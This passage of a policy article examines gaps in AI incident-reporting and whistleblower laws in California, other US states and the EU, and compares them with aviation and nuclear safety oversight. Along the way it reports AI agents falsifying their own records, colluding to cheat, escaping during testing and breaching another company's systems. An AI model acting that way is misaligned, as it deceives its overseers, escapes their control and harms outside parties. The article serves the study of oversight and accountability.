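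METR's report, published 16 days after Snow spoke, greatly strengthened the case for deception. It described agents researching how to falsify their own records, and some succeeding. The state may still be right about the law as written, because the requirement to show increased catastrophic risk remains a serious obstacle. Still, officials answered before the public had some of the most relevant evidence. As Arnold and Llerena argue, a reporting law should produce the information needed to judge an incident, but this one requires much of that information before anyone has to report.

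Legislators had narrowed the bill to reduce opposition. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes, which limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

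Even if the intrusion had qualified, the public would have learned little from the official report. A developer has to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use. The report is exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without names. OpenAI disclosed far more in its voluntary report, including the mistaken advice of June 27.

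It is also hard to tell whether companies are following the law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing models without publishing the "loss of control" risk ratings its plan had promised. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

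### Proposals for a stronger law

On August 21 OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

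This wording would very probably cover the July breach. It might not cover the discovery of June 27, when responders found agents misusing OpenAI's own systems. A law meant to catch precursors would also have to cover escapes that stay inside the company. If it had, and if the internal team's observations around May 26 had counted as a discovery, a 15-day deadline would have fallen around June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The report might have prompted someone at OpenAI to work out what was happening, or it might have sat unread at a state office.

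New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53, but they would not have filled this gap. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* noted in 2025 that New York's bill then required companies to report some incidents that only had the potential to cause serious harm. But Arnold and Llerena found that all three states now define a critical safety incident identically. Sharing California's definition saves companies from following three different rules, but it also leaves the same gap in all three states.

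Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or failures of safety and security, even when nobody gets hurt. They would also let agencies update the rules, and investigate further when the first report isn't enough. Companies could report less urgent incidents periodically and anonymously, so that those that look hardest for problems don't suffer for it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) likewise concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

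A broader law would produce many more reports, some of them trivial, and the state would need people able to assess them. This problem is manageable, since American aviation's reporting system handles thousands of reports a month. But its staff have had 50 years to learn which reports are important, and AI companies' tests change every few months.

### Who can speak up

Employees can report a danger when their managers don't. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a person in the company who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done.

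The law protects only whistleblowers who are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* points out that the law leaves out thousands of other staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers and board members. To be protected, eligible employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk.

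An engineer who maintained OpenAI's internal software and saw the agents' messages in May might have failed both tests, because maintaining software isn't necessarily a safety job and a few strange messages fall far short of a danger to 50 people. An older California law protects employees in general who report suspected lawbreaking, but it helps little if what they saw was legal.

Whistleblower protection also doesn't help people who want to admit their own mistakes, as pilots can through NASA's reporting system. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue have no comparable outside system where they could explain in confidence why the decision had seemed reasonable. Their explanation might be more useful to other companies than a description of the software flaw.

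### The European inquiry

The European Commission can demand information that California never received. Its AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were not enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. In October the office confirmed that it had asked both companies for information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use.

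Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). For a company with sales of $500 million, that would be $15 million, or 15 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

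The AI Act exempts research, however, and both companies' models escaped during testing. Legal experts therefore doubt that the Act covers these incidents, though people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks properly. If the exemption applies, European law will have a gap much like California's, because companies often test their most capable models with the fewest safeguards before customers can use them.

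California's attorney general has also opened an inquiry, and Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. These inquiries could obtain the internal messages that METR had no authority to demand. But a prosecutor mainly decides whether someone broke the law, and OpenAI's worst decisions may have been legal.

### What is missing

The table compares these arrangements with those in American aviation and nuclear power.

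| Task | Aviation and nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect reports of small failures | NASA accepts confidential reports from anyone | Each company keeps its own records |
| Warn other companies | NASA issues alerts; INPO sends lessons to every nuclear utility | Companies publish what they choose |
| Investigate serious events | The NTSB investigates air accidents | METR investigates by invitation; officials can look for violations |
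| Check that companies act on the lessons | INPO visits each plant every two years | Mostly the company itself |
| Stop dangerous work | The NRC can shut a reactor | Usually the company's own staff |

OpenAI published a detailed account of the intrusion 44 days after it ended, while Kemeny's commission took seven months to report on Three Mile Island. Hugging Face announced the attack within days, and METR's report described in detail to other developers how agents can work together to cheat. Some of this speed came from OpenAI's willingness to cooperate, which a badly designed law could discourage.

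But a company's cooperation is least dependable when the facts would embarrass it. The agreement with METR covered the agents' messages but not the staff's decisions, although both helped cause the breach. A permanent investigator would need access to both, and the right to publish its conclusions without the company's approval. It could still let the company remove details that would help an attacker.

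The NTSB's warnings about Washington's airspace were ignored, which shows that besides an investigator, someone has to return months later and check what has changed. OpenAI has promised that its staff will pause a test when they can't explain an alert, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. So far, no outside body has the regular job of checking whether staff keep that promise when a pause would delay a new model.
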